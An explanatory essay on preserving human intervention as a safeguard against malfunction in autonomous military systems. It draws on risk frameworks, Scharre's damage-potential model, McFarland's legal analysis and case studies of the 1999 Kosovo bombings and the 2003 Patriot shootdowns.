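# Keeping human intervention possible as a safeguard against malfunction in autonomous military systems

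## How keeping intervention possible reduces risk

Autonomous military systems are weapons, aircraft, boats and ground vehicles that carry out a task on their own once someone has activated them. The task can range from flying a survey route to finding and attacking targets. Armed forces can preserve intervention possibility, which is a working means for a person to redirect, halt, abort or disable a system after its activation. Examples include a radio command that diverts a missile, a switch that stops a gun from firing, and an order that brings a drone home.

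Military writers on risk give two reasons for keeping human intervention possible. The first is that circumstances may change after launch, for example if civilians walk into the target area, friendly troops advance faster than planned or a ceasefire takes effect. The weapon still works as intended, but its operators no longer want the attack. The second is malfunction, meaning any behaviour that the operators did not intend, whether it comes from a broken part, a software fault, a wrong identification or a situation that nobody foresaw. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), classes this as "unintentional" risk, which any complex and hazardous technology carries. With a weapon, the feared outcome is an unintended engagement, a use of force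 against people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack.

Operators may need to intervene because circumstances have changed or because the weapon has malfunctioned. A spotter or headquarters may notice a change in circumstances in time to abort the attack before the weapon strikes anything, but the first sign of a malfunction is often a shot the weapon should not have fired.

### Intervention as a risk treatment

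Under ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general guideline on risk management, an organisation first identifies risks, then analyses how likely and how severe each one is and how existing controls affect it. It evaluates the results against the level of risk it has decided to tolerate, chooses treatments to change the risk, and monitors whether they work and whether the risk has changed. The guideline distinguishes treatments that change the likelihood of an event from those that change its consequences. An organisation can also give up the activity, remove the source of the risk, share the risk with others or knowingly keep it. The risk that remains after treatment is called residual risk.

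An armed drone might mistake a friendly vehicle for an enemy one. Analysts estimate how often the sensor would make that mistake and how many vehicles the drone could then hit. A commander who finds the risk too high can ground the drone, improve the sensor, load fewer missiles, or keep a radio link so an operator can order the drone to cease fire. The link can limit the harm after a sensor error, but it does not make the error less likely.

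Military authors use this vocabulary too, though not always from this source. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, lists ISO 31000 among the publications behind its process for fielding AI. It takes its definition of risk from MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, which defines risk as a combination of the severity of a mishap and the probability that it will occur. According to the paper, safety engineers in American defence use that standard's hazard analyses and acceptance matrices, while commercial and academic developers may cite ISO 31000 or have no background in standards. The paper starts from the premise that nobody can make a system entirely free of risk, so the question is whether the known residual risks fit the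 operational requirements, the policy constraints and the risk tolerance of the people accountable for them.

Kapusta and colleagues also make monitoring a separate phase, in which the people responsible for a fielded system watch for anomalies, drift in its input data and signs of mishaps, and reassess it at regular intervals. The Asser Institute's *Iterative assessment* presents similar work by the lawyer Jonathan Kwik, who proposes using evaluations after deployment to learn from incidents rather than accept that they will recur. This monitoring covers a whole fleet over months, whereas an operator ready to stop a single machine monitors it over seconds. The rest of the argument concerns the operator's monitoring.

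*A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, uses a scheme from climate science that divides risk into hazard, exposure (who and what is within reach), vulnerability (how badly the hazard would hurt them) and response. Response includes remote deactivation and mechanisms for halting or suspending an attack, as well as geofencing and limits on how long a weapon may operate. Geofencing and time limits are set before launch, so unlike remote deactivation, they keep working when nobody can communicate with the weapon.

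### Three arrangements between operator and machine

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, classifies systems by what a person can do while they run. In semi-autonomous operation ("human in the loop"), the machine performs a step and then waits, and a weapon of this type attacks only after a person approves that engagement. In supervised operation ("human on the loop"), the machine proceeds unless a person stops it. In fully autonomous operation ("human out of the loop"), no person can observe and correct the machine in time while it performs its task.

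These labels describe a machine's situation more than its intelligence. A household thermostat runs fully autonomously while its owner is out, but it is supervised while she is watching it from her phone and can change it. A drone can also switch from one type to another in mid-flight. Once it loses its link, its supervisors are out of the loop, even if the manual classes it as supervised, and its behaviour depends on the automatic fallback its builders gave it.

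Usage varies enough to cause confusion. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) uses a definition of autonomous weapons that includes supervised systems an operator can override, while some other definitions cover only weapons that nobody can stop after launch. Under these narrower definitions, an autonomous weapon that allows intervention is a contradiction in terms. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, use a finer scale of five levels that separates a person who must approve a target from one who has only a short time to veto it. The threefold division is enough for assessing risk because it tracks the most important quantity, the time between a failure and its correction.

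### Scharre's model of damage potential

Scharre divides control over an autonomous system into two components. The operator can predict how the system will behave where she uses it, including the conditions under which it will fail, and she can take corrective action when it does not behave as she intended. A failure is a loss of control in this sense. Risk is the probability of a failure together with its consequence. The consequence is the system's damage potential, which is the damage it could do before someone corrects it or it stops by itself.

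The damage an autonomous weapon can do when it malfunctions depends on five factors. The first is inherent hazard, which is how much harm a single mistake does, given the armament, the type of target and the surroundings. A weapon with 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser, and one that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets radars. The second is the delay between the failure and its correction, which depends on the type of control, communication lags and how quickly the operator responds. The third is the speed of engagements, which determines how much the weapon does within that delay. The fourth is magazine depth, the total ordnance on board, which limits the number of attacks. The fifth is geographic reach, which determines how many wrong targets the weapon can come across.

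Scharre shows how the factors work by imagining four different weapons with the same flawed radar-seeking sensor, which mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

The HARM, an American missile that homes in on radars, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target its operator already has in mind. It could hit a wrong target only if one lay within its seeker's narrow view during that short flight, and after one bad shot the operator can stop firing. The Harpy, a munition that circles over an area until it finds a radar and dives into it, can stay up for more than two and a half hours, so it has far more chance of encountering a wrong target. Its operators may be unable to recall those already in the air, but each Harpy can destroy only one target. Two hypothetical drones carry several missiles each and return to base. One sends each target to a controller for approval,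 which reduces its damage potential to about that of the HARM. The other attacks without approval, and it could roam for 8 to 24 hours over thousands of miles and keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

The sensor is equally bad in all four cases, but the harm that one error can cause differs. The comparison also shows that the model's factors can affect the likelihood of an error as well as its consequences, since a weapon that searches longer and over a wider area is also more likely to make a first mistake. Scharre wrote when such drones were still speculative, and his comparison is a thought experiment with no failure data behind it. It is still convincing because it assumes only that the flaw persists and that the weapon has more to fire.

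### Why the safeguard seldom prevents the first mistake

People in or on the loop may not learn that a system is failing until after it has failed. Scharre concludes that they act as a fail-safe, limiting the harm once something has gone wrong. He gives the example of a self-driving car with a steering wheel and a brake. At low speed, an attentive driver can use them to keep a faulty car from continuing through a crowd, even if the driver fails to prevent the first collision. The controls offer only the illusion of control when the driver is distracted at highway speed in dense traffic.

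Other measures, such as better testing, software verification, training and protection against hacking, lower the probability of a malfunction, but only so far. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the lower rate it would have roughly 2,000 to 10,000 errors, most of them presumably harmless. Testers can also miss a condition that everyone knows exists. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment, their onboard computers failed.

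Intervention usually doesn't change the probability of a first error, but there are two exceptions. First, requiring approval before each engagement can prevent an error if the approver has enough information and doesn't just rubber-stamp the request. The best-known case involved a warning system rather than a weapon. In September 1983, a Soviet computer reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and reported a malfunction. He was right, as satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Second, aborting an attack after circumstances change can prevent even the first wrong strike.

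Intervention can also do damage. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disengaged when the airspeed sensors froze. The aircraft was flying normally, but the pilots misread the situation, stalled it and crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Operators can also wrongly override a machine that is working properly, so a full assessment of the safeguard has to weigh needless halts and bad corrections against the disasters averted. Scharre acknowledges that people sometimes intervene when they should not, but his model does not include this risk.

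If a machine errs less often than a soldier would, holding it back for human correction could lead to more deaths. Scharre accepts that a weapon may be less likely to fail than a person, but points out that it can still carry more risk if its rare failure is a massacre. How to weigh a small chance of a very large loss against a larger chance of a small one must be decided in the evaluation step, and can't be settled by engineering measurement. Blanchard and colleagues would leave the decision to deliberation among many parties, though they concede that for weapons used across borders it is hard even to say which community should deliberate.

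### McFarland's legal argument

The legal scholar McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* (2022), approaches risk management through international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Its treaties never mention autonomous weapons, and it prescribes no particular degree of human intervention. But it requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to take precautions to spare civilians, and those who carry it out to take constant care. McFarland reasons that these people must therefore keep the practical ability to fulfil these duties.

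He says that ability depends on two conditions. The responsible person needs enough information about the attack, the weapon's behaviour and how it interacts with targets and surroundings, and enough ability to affect the weapon as circumstances change. Both are necessary, because an operator who sees a problem on a video feed can't intervene without a command link, and an operator with a stop button but no feed wouldn't know when to press it.

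Some treaty provisions suggest a very high standard of human control over weapons, but practice has long tolerated less. Operators cannot steer every missile in flight, and armies leave mines unattended for long periods. McFarland resolves this tension by treating the legal requirement as a matter of managing risk. The operator of a manual weapon mainly has a duty to operate it in a certain way. When a weapon is autonomous, its control system takes over part of the operator's role, and the person's duty becomes to watch for and respond to developments that would unacceptably raise the risk of a violation.

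The law therefore sets no single minimum level of intervention. A weapon that hunts submarines in an empty stretch of ocean may need little, while the same degree of freedom over a town may be unlawful. This flexibility makes it easy to use the argument to support permissive positions. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) places McFarland among the more permissive commentators and quotes him as saying that autonomous weapons may greatly reduce the need for direct human intervention, with an ellipsis in the middle of the phrase. His own summary refers to "the need for, or the possibility of," such intervention. It is good if a weapon rarely needs correcting but hazardous if nobody can correct it, and the same design may have both properties.

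McFarland also considers a narrower risk than Scharre does. He is concerned with breaches of humanitarian law, and a weapon that destroys its own side's tanks may not breach that law. UNIDIR similarly points out that accidents in general can harm people in many more situations than the law of war covers. A military that kept only as much human intervention as the law requires could still risk mass friendly fire.

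Among the risks specific to autonomous weapons, McFarland lists complex control software, the tendency of automated systems to fail at challenges their developers did not prepare them for, and the possibility of "runaway failure" if no person can intervene. In a runaway failure, nothing in the machine ends the malfunction. A jammed gun stops firing, but a gun that misidentifies friendly aircraft as enemy ones goes on to fire at the next aircraft because its software detects no error. It stops only when it runs out of ammunition or fuel, reaches a limit that someone set beforehand, or is stopped by a person.

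### How delay turns into wrong engagements

Simple arithmetic shows what the person contributes. The figures that follow are illustrative and describe no real weapon. Suppose a supervised weapon develops a fault and begins to attack wrong targets at a steady rate, and that every shot during the fault is wrong. The number of wrong engagements before a halt is the smaller of two quantities, the magazine and the firing rate multiplied by the total delay:

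*N* = min(*M*, *r* × *D*)

Here *M* is the number of missiles on board, *r* is the rate of fire and *D* is the total time from the first wrong shot until the weapon stops. *D* includes the time for the operator to notice that something is wrong, decide to act and transmit the command, and for the weapon to carry it out. In this example, these four steps take 30, 15, 5 and 10 seconds, so *D* is 60 seconds, and the weapon has 16 missiles.

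If the launcher fires once every 20 seconds, it makes 3 wrong engagements in the minute before the halt takes effect, and 13 of its 16 missiles remain. If it fires once every 2 seconds, it launches all 16 in 30 seconds, which is about when the operator notices the fault.

| Total delay before the halt | One shot every 20 seconds | One shot every 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 1 | 3 |
| 20 seconds | 1 | 10 |
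| 60 seconds | 3 | 16 (magazine empty) |
| No halt possible | 16 | 16 |

If the fault occurs once in a thousand missions, the slow weapon makes 3 wrong engagements over those missions with a supervisor and 16 without one. The supervisor prevents about four fifths of the wrong engagements without changing the chance of a failure. The supervisor makes no difference with the fast weapon, which fires all 16 missiles in 32 seconds. Cutting the delay before intervention from 60 seconds to 40 would still be too slow. Intervention would prevent wrong engagements only if it came within 32 seconds, and limiting them to 3 would require a halt within 6 seconds. Engineers could get the same result by slowing the weapon down or loading 3 missiles instead of 16, but either change would reduce its fighting power.

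Scharre's accident histories suggest that understanding a failing system can take much longer than a minute. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, with some 2,000 alarms in the control room, operators needed eight minutes to find that one valve was wrongly closed and two hours and 20 minutes to find that another was stuck open. On Apollo 13, the astronauts and ground control took 17 minutes to trace their strange instrument readings to the source. But these people had to find the cause before they could act, because a reactor core keeps heating after shutdown and a spacecraft in flight cannot stop for repairs. A gun can quickly be made safe by stopping it from firing. Its operator needs to know that it is firing at the wrong things, but not why, so halting it is quicker than repairing it, and a crude stop command can be more useful than a sophisticated set of controls. Experiments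 are needed to show how reliably supervisors notice a fault in the first place.

The same formula applies to the control types. In semi-autonomous operation, the machine pauses after every shot, so it cannot fire faster than a person approves shots. The loss is the number of wrong targets the person approves before becoming suspicious. In fully autonomous operation, the delay before a person can intervene is longer than the mission, so the loss depends on how much ammunition the weapon carries. The formula omits reach, which limits how many wrong targets a weapon can find and hit. It also omits inherent hazard, because it treats every hit as equally bad.

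### Faults that identical units share

Militaries usually field many weapons of the same type, and a software flaw or exploitable weakness in one is probably present in all of them. Scharre therefore asks planners to consider aggregate damage potential, the harm that all units of a type operating at one time could do if they began to fail together. He regards this potential for shared failure as a key difference between machines and soldiers. One person's error can kill many people, but thousands of people across a battlefield will almost never make exactly the same mistake in the same way.

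In the illustrative case, the loss is multiplied by the number of units that share the fault and meet its trigger. Ten of the slow weapons make 30 wrong engagements before a halt at 60 seconds, and ten of the fast ones make 160. These are upper bounds, because some units will meet the trigger later than others or never. A supervisor who sees one weapon malfunction can stop the other nine before they fire, if they have not yet met the trigger. This is the only way that intervening after a malfunction prevents first mistakes.

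How many wrong engagements an operator can prevent depends on how the stop command works. Suppose one operator supervises all ten slow weapons, and they all begin to fail at once. If she has to halt them one by one, the first after 60 seconds and each of the others 10 seconds after the one before, the last weapon fires for two and a half minutes and the total rises from 30 wrong engagements to 55. A common stop command would bring the total back to 30, but a false alarm would then take ten working weapons out of action, which is also a serious failure during an enemy attack.

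## Steering a weapon away in flight, Kosovo 1999

In the spring of 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia to force its troops out of Kosovo. Some American F-15E crews carried the AGM-130, a long-range guided bomb with a 2,000-pound warhead. It had a camera in its nose, and the crew could still steer it in the last seconds before impact. Two attacks that April show why this ability matters when the target area contains something the planners did not expect. On 12 April a crew hit a passenger train on a railway bridge and then attacked the same bridge again. On 17 April another crew steered its weapon away from what looked like a church.

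The AGM-130 was barely autonomous, because an officer in the aircraft usually guided it on its final approach. These attacks therefore tested the safeguard under favourable conditions, since the person who had to intervene was trained, already watching the screen and at the controls. The supervisor of a self-guiding weapon cannot count on all of these advantages.

### The church

In *Why the Next Fighter Will Be Manned, and the One After That* (2015), Mike Pietrucha, an American colonel who flew in the F-15E, describes how two F-15Es set out to destroy a mobile early-warning radar in Serbia. One of them launched an AGM-130 at coordinates supplied by the air operations centre. As the weapon approached, the crew still could not find the radar in its video. Twelve seconds before impact the image sharpened, and the two captains thought the shape they saw was a tower, then a church. With three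 seconds left, the weapons officer said "I'm ditching in this field" and steered the bomb into empty ground several hundred metres away. Aircrew who reviewed the tape after the flight could not identify a radar, but they could clearly see the outline of a Serbian Orthodox church.

Pietrucha did not fly the mission, but he was one of the reviewers and had seen the tape. He tells the story in an essay against replacing fighter crews with machines, so he had reason to pick a case in which a crew did well. Scharre quotes the same passage without adding independent evidence. Pietrucha also reports that much the same thing happened two weeks later on a mission he led. The crews in his flight of four aircraft found a church in the crosshairs and ditched their weapons. The crews of four more aircraft in the same strike found a private car and a busload of nuns at their target, and took their weapons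 home.

On 17 April, only the crew's knowledge changed after launch. The weapon had not malfunctioned, and the church had been there all along. The reviewers wondered whether a radar had ever stood there or whether their own command had made a mistake. An operator often can't tell a radar that drove off an hour ago from a wrong coordinate, because they look the same on the screen, and in either case the remedy is to steer the weapon away.

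### What the diversion depended on

To steer the weapon away, the crew needed an image from it, a data link, control of the weapon and somewhere harmless to send it. The U.S. Air Force's *AGM-130 Missile* describes the first three. A television or infrared seeker in the nose produced an image of the target, which a data link sent to a cockpit monitor. The seeker could lock on to a target and guide the weapon automatically, or the weapons officer could steer it by hand, sending commands over the same link.

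The weapon could guide itself for much of its flight. In a news report archived by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 1998), the AGM-130's test manager explains that weapons officers used to have to concentrate on the weapon for its whole flight, which might take two minutes or more, and that this could distract them from defending the aircraft. Satellite guidance removed most of that burden. One officer said he could now more or less forget the weapon until about 40 seconds before impact. If the crew of 17 April worked that way, they watched the weapon closely for about 40 seconds, and for the first 28 the picture was not clear enough to act on.

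The picture and the link met McFarland's two conditions, enough information and enough ability to affect the weapon. The crew also had the authority to throw away an expensive weapon on its own judgement. Pietrucha describes no call to the operations centre, and there was hardly time for one. There was also a field to steer the weapon into. Over a dense town, the same crew with the same equipment might have had to choose between hitting the church and hitting a street of houses.

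### The train

The fullest review of the other attack came from a committee that examined the bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, the ICTY. The committee worked from documents, including NATO's answers to written questions and a technical study by a German named Ekkehard Wenz. It acknowledged in its report that its members did not travel to Yugoslavia.

At about 11.40 on 12 April, an American aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in eastern Serbia, which NATO believed was part of a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo. A five-carriage passenger train was crossing. The first bomb cut the second coach in half. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, but the train had slid forward after the first impact and the bomb hit parts of it too. The committee counted at least ten dead and 15 injured.

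The type of weapon is in some doubt. The committee referred to laser-guided bombs, while an American deputy defence secretary called the weapon electro-optically guided. Amnesty International's *"Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) cites a New York Times report in which Washington officials identified the aircraft as an F-15E and the weapon as an AGM-130. The published videos came from cameras in the weapons' noses, which fits the AGM-130 better than a laser-guided bomb.

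The larger dispute is over how much time the crew had to divert the bomb. The day after the attack, General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, showed reporters the cockpit video and told them that the pilot had been staring at his aim point and saw the train with less than a second to go, when he could no longer "dump" the bomb. Months later a German newspaper reported that the tape had run at about three times normal speed. CBS News' *Did NATO Alter Bombing Tape?* carried differing official replies. A Pentagon spokesman blamed the normal process of converting gun-camera footage, and a NATO spokesman blamed a software error in the analysts' computers. NATO gave Amnesty a third explanation, that analysts had sped up the tape because they had so much to review. Both NATO and the Pentagon maintained that the crew could not have diverted the weapon in any case.

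Wenz calculated that the crew had considerably longer than Clark claimed, and he believed that the weapons officer had aimed at the train deliberately. The committee rejected that accusation because the crosshairs stayed on the bridge throughout and the train came into view only while the bomb was in flight. It was more cautious about the timing, reasoning that even if Wenz was right, the crew had in all probability less than 7 or 8 seconds to react, in a fast aircraft over hostile territory. The estimates therefore range from under one second to nearly eight.

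### The last useful moment

For any weapon in flight there is a point after which an order to divert makes no difference. Suppose the weapon must shift its point of impact sideways by a distance *x* to spare whatever is there, that it can accelerate sideways at a rate *a*, and that the link delays picture and command by a total of *L* seconds. The last useful moment, counted back from impact, is then roughly:

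*t* = *L* + √(2*x*/*a*)

The table uses an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, about that of gravity. This is an illustrative value, not the AGM-130's. The right-hand column assumes that the picture clears 12 seconds before impact, as it did on 17 April.

| Distance to safe ground | Link delay | Last useful moment before impact | Time to notice and decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 metres | none | 3.2 seconds | 8.8 seconds |
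| 50 metres | 3 seconds | 6.2 seconds | 5.8 seconds |
| 300 metres | none | 7.7 seconds | 4.3 seconds |
| 300 metres | 3 seconds | 10.7 seconds | 1.3 seconds |

The crew of 17 April took nine seconds to notice and decide, which left three seconds to steer. By this reckoning, they could move the weapon only 45 metres in that time, slightly short of 50. Moving it 300 metres sideways in three seconds would take nearly seven times the acceleration of gravity. Pietrucha's round figures may therefore be a little off. Alternatively, the field may have been short of the church under a shallow flight path, which would need a gentler turn, or the officer may have begun to steer before speaking.

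The delay in the link matters as much as the agility of the weapon. The crew was in an aircraft some miles away, but Pietrucha puts the lag for remotely piloted aircraft at up to three seconds. An operator who made the same decision with that much delay would have seen the bomb hit the church before the command arrived.

If Clark's figure is right, the Grdelica crew could not have steered the bomb clear of the train, because one second of steering at the assumed rate moves the impact by only 5 metres. With 7 or 8 seconds, a person who reacted instantly could have moved it by 245 to 320 metres, enough to miss the train, but nobody reacts instantly. If recognising the train had taken as long as recognising the church did, the bomb would have hit before the officer recognised it. A train moving onto a bridge is probably easier to identify than a blurred tower, but the officer was looking at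 a screen of about 5 inches and concentrating on the crosshairs, as the job required. Clark also said the bomb was "locked". If the crew needed time to break the lock and take over by hand, they would have had to react even earlier.

The crew had much more time before the second bomb. Clark said the pilot circled back, which takes a fighter longer than 8 seconds, although nobody has published the exact interval. By then the crew knew it had hit a train, and it could have prevented the second strike without a data link because the bomb was still on the aircraft. Clark said the pilot believed he still had a mission to accomplish and chose the far end of what Clark called a relatively long bridge, but smoke and cloud covered it as the weapon came in. Wenz put the bridge's length at about 50 metres, so the far end was close to the train. Amnesty pointed out that an aircraft could have flown over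 to check for trains before the first launch, and the crew could have waited for this one to pass. Such a check would not have required steering a weapon, though it would have exposed an aircraft to air defences.

How often crews diverted weapons during the campaign is unknown. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that crews steered some off course to spare civilians they saw only at the last moment, and it claims that only 20 of about 23,000 munitions caused collateral damage or civilian casualties. That figure looks far too low. Amnesty International cites an estimate by Human Rights Watch, which visited many of the sites, that about 500 civilians died in some 90 incidents, and 20 munitions can't account for 90 incidents. The church case shows that in-flight steering can work, but we can't tell how reliably without a count of the diversions.

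### Three jobs for one person

Scharre uses the church example to distinguish three roles that people perform when a weapon selects and attacks a target. As essential operators, they perform tasks the weapon needs to work properly. As moral agents, they judge whether force is appropriate, for instance whether a target is worth the expected harm to civilians. As fail-safes, they can change or halt the weapon's operation if it begins to fail or circumstances change.

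The crew of 17 April performed all three at once. The bomb needed their steering to be accurate, they judged that hitting a church was unacceptable, and they called off the attack when the scene did not match the briefing. Pietrucha thinks the crew would probably have ditched the weapon even if they had found the radar next to the church, because the consequences of hitting the church would have outweighed the gain. In that case the target information would have been correct, and only the crew's moral judgement would have stopped the attack.

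A machine can take over one human role while people keep others. Scharre's civilian example is life support, where machines keep a patient alive and people decide whether to continue. His military example is a bomb that steers itself to satellite coordinates. Nobody needs to guide it, so people are no longer essential operators. If they can observe the target just before impact and abort the attack over a network connection, they remain moral agents and fail-safes.

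He adds in a footnote that they need enough time, and that the pressures that led engineers to automate the steering may leave people too little. Automating the steering also makes it harder for people to stay attentive. The officer steering an AGM-130 had to watch the screen because the weapon would otherwise miss. Someone who only has to watch for a reason to abort will usually see nothing, and may have several weapons to follow. Later experiments on missile retargeting examine how well people do under such conditions.

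Weapons of this kind have been in service for years. Doke, reporting on the Kosovo campaign for the aviation news site FlightGlobal, described the AGM-130 as retargetable. Among weapons in service in 2025 and 2026, the US Navy's Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile has a two-way satellite link that lets controllers redirect it in flight to another target, and the StormBreaker glide bomb can receive new target information over a data link after release. A link for sending new coordinates does not by itself show the target live. If a bus pulls up outside the building a Tomahawk is about to hit, a controller can act only if someone sees the bus, whether in person or through a drone or satellite, and word reaches the controller while the missile can still turn.

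### The duty to cancel or suspend

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one or has special protection. The same applies if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, treats Article 57(2) as codifying customary law that binds every state.

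Amnesty argued that the second bomb at Grdelica appeared to breach this duty. It said the crew knew the train was on the bridge, whether or not smoke hid its exact position, and should have stopped unless destroying the bridge at that moment was important enough to justify the likely deaths. NATO had never claimed that it was. The tribunal's committee split over whether the second attack involved recklessness but agreed that the case did not meet its criteria for opening an investigation. The committee was deciding whether to start a criminal case, so its conclusion does not settle whether the crew complied with Article 57.

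The duty applies to an attack as a whole, which may involve many weapons. Two days after Grdelica, NATO aircraft bombed vehicles near Djakovica, in Kosovo, and killed around 70 to 75 people, many of them refugees. In the committee's reconstruction, the first bomb fell at about 11.10 and the last had fallen by 12.45. At about 12.40, someone voiced doubt that this was a Serb military convoy. The order to suspend attacks until the target could be verified came at around 13.00, which may have prevented further attacks but was too late for the people already hit. The committee credited NATO with stopping once crews realised civilians were present.

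It remains unclear whether the rule obliges a military to build weapons that someone can call off. Article 57(2)(b) does not specify who must cancel an attack or mention data links, and armies have always fired shells that nobody can recall. The duty could be read as applying only where cancelling is feasible, so someone who cannot stop a weapon would break no rule by failing to stop it.

Jensen argues that the rules on precautions require an analysis but do not require a human to perform it, and that autonomous systems might one day perform it as well as people or better. He quotes the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of the law of cyber operations. It recognises that some people who carry out attacks can identify the target and cancel, while others only deliver a weapon to a place someone else has chosen. The second group need verify only what is feasible for them. Jensen also uses a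 scenario from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which a pilot in bad weather bombs a target he cannot see, relying on planners, lawyers and the aircraft's computers. Jensen says that such attacks happen all the time and that responsibility for them extends up the chain of command.

He is right about the practice, but the church incident shows that it can be dangerous. The crew of 17 April also relied on coordinates from higher up, and nobody caught the error until the last 12 seconds. Spreading responsibility over a chain of command helps to decide afterwards who must answer for a mistake, but somebody in the chain still has to be able to see the mistake during the attack and stop the weapon.

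The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) holds that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions presuppose an assessment specific to the context of each attack. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) treats this as a requirement for human assessments. In an earlier statement, which Jensen quotes in order to dispute it, the ICRC added that the design and use of AI systems in attacks must enable combatants to make these judgements. That comes close to requiring the technical means for such judgement, but leaves open whether judgement before launch is enough. SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, finds common ground in the view that the people legally responsible must be able to reasonably foresee and limit a weapon's behaviour and effects, though states differ over the details.

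Article 57 also requires attackers to take feasible precautions when they choose their weapons, so an attacker who chooses a weapon without an abort link has to do more of the checking beforehand and keep the time between the last check and the impact short. A train has little time to arrive if a shell lands 40 seconds after a spotter has looked at the target, but several trains may cross a railway bridge during a missile's hour-long flight towards it. This rule is easier to defend than requiring abort links on every weapon, which would outlaw ordinary artillery, or requiring none, which would let a military escape the duty to cancel by buying weapons that nobody can contact.

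## Halting a system that misidentifies aircraft, the Patriot in 2003

In Iraq in 2003, the Patriot, the US Army's ground-based defence against missiles and aircraft, misidentified what it was shooting at. Over Kosovo, by contrast, the bombs had gone where their crews steered them, and the danger came from what was at the target. On 23 March, Patriot software classified a British Tornado bomber as a missile, and the crew shot it down. About two days later, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to him. On 2 April, Patriot batteries shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter. The two shootdowns killed three airmen. People could hold back the launchers throughout, so these incidents test whether people can contain a malfunction they failed to prevent.

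### What the computer decides and what the crew decides

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where the crew watches tracks on screens. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and an Air Force authority above it can permit or forbid them to fire. The computer classifies each track by how the object flies and by other signs, including its answer to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query. The battery sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply automatically. The computer treats a missing reply as evidence that the aircraft is not friendly.

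Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* that the crew's role depends on which of two operating modes the system is in. Semi-automatic mode keeps an operator in the loop, while in automatic mode the battery fires unless the operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which a crew can influence the computer's decision process. A contractor's engineer told him that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where no friendly aircraft fly. Patriot operates in much more crowded airspace, so the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War they needed it, because engaging a ballistic missile involves too many steps in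 too little time for people to direct each one. Hawley says the Army came home overconfident and kept relying on automatic mode.

In 2003 Patriot's job was to shoot down ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel. Batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, but Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. Over 30 days, the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board counted eight successes and one probable success. In the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a theatre that held some 60 Patriot units.

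A system can be right almost every time and still be dangerous if it encounters far more friendly aircraft than missiles. If every Patriot unit had tracked every sortie, there would have been about 2.5 million encounters with friendly aircraft. If the software had mistaken an aircraft for a missile once in a million encounters, it would have raised two or three false alarms alongside nine real ones, so about one alarm in five would have been false. This calculation is crude because no unit tracked every sortie, but the actual result was similar. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft.

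### The Tornado

The fullest public account of the first loss is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to a base in Kuwait at 2.48 am local time. As it began its descent, its flight profile met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of these missiles available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

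The battery's crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared showing an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired. Scharre says the battery was in semi-autonomous mode, so a person approved the shot.

The battery received no identification signal from the Tornado because of two separate faults. The battery's encrypted IFF was working, but the Tornado's transponder was not, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it, and the board suspected that poor communications had contributed to this. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring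 battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the system was operating without human control. With a wider picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The crew could have prevented the loss by waiting. The board found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. If an anti-radiation missile had really been approaching, waiting could also have let it destroy the radar and kill the crew.

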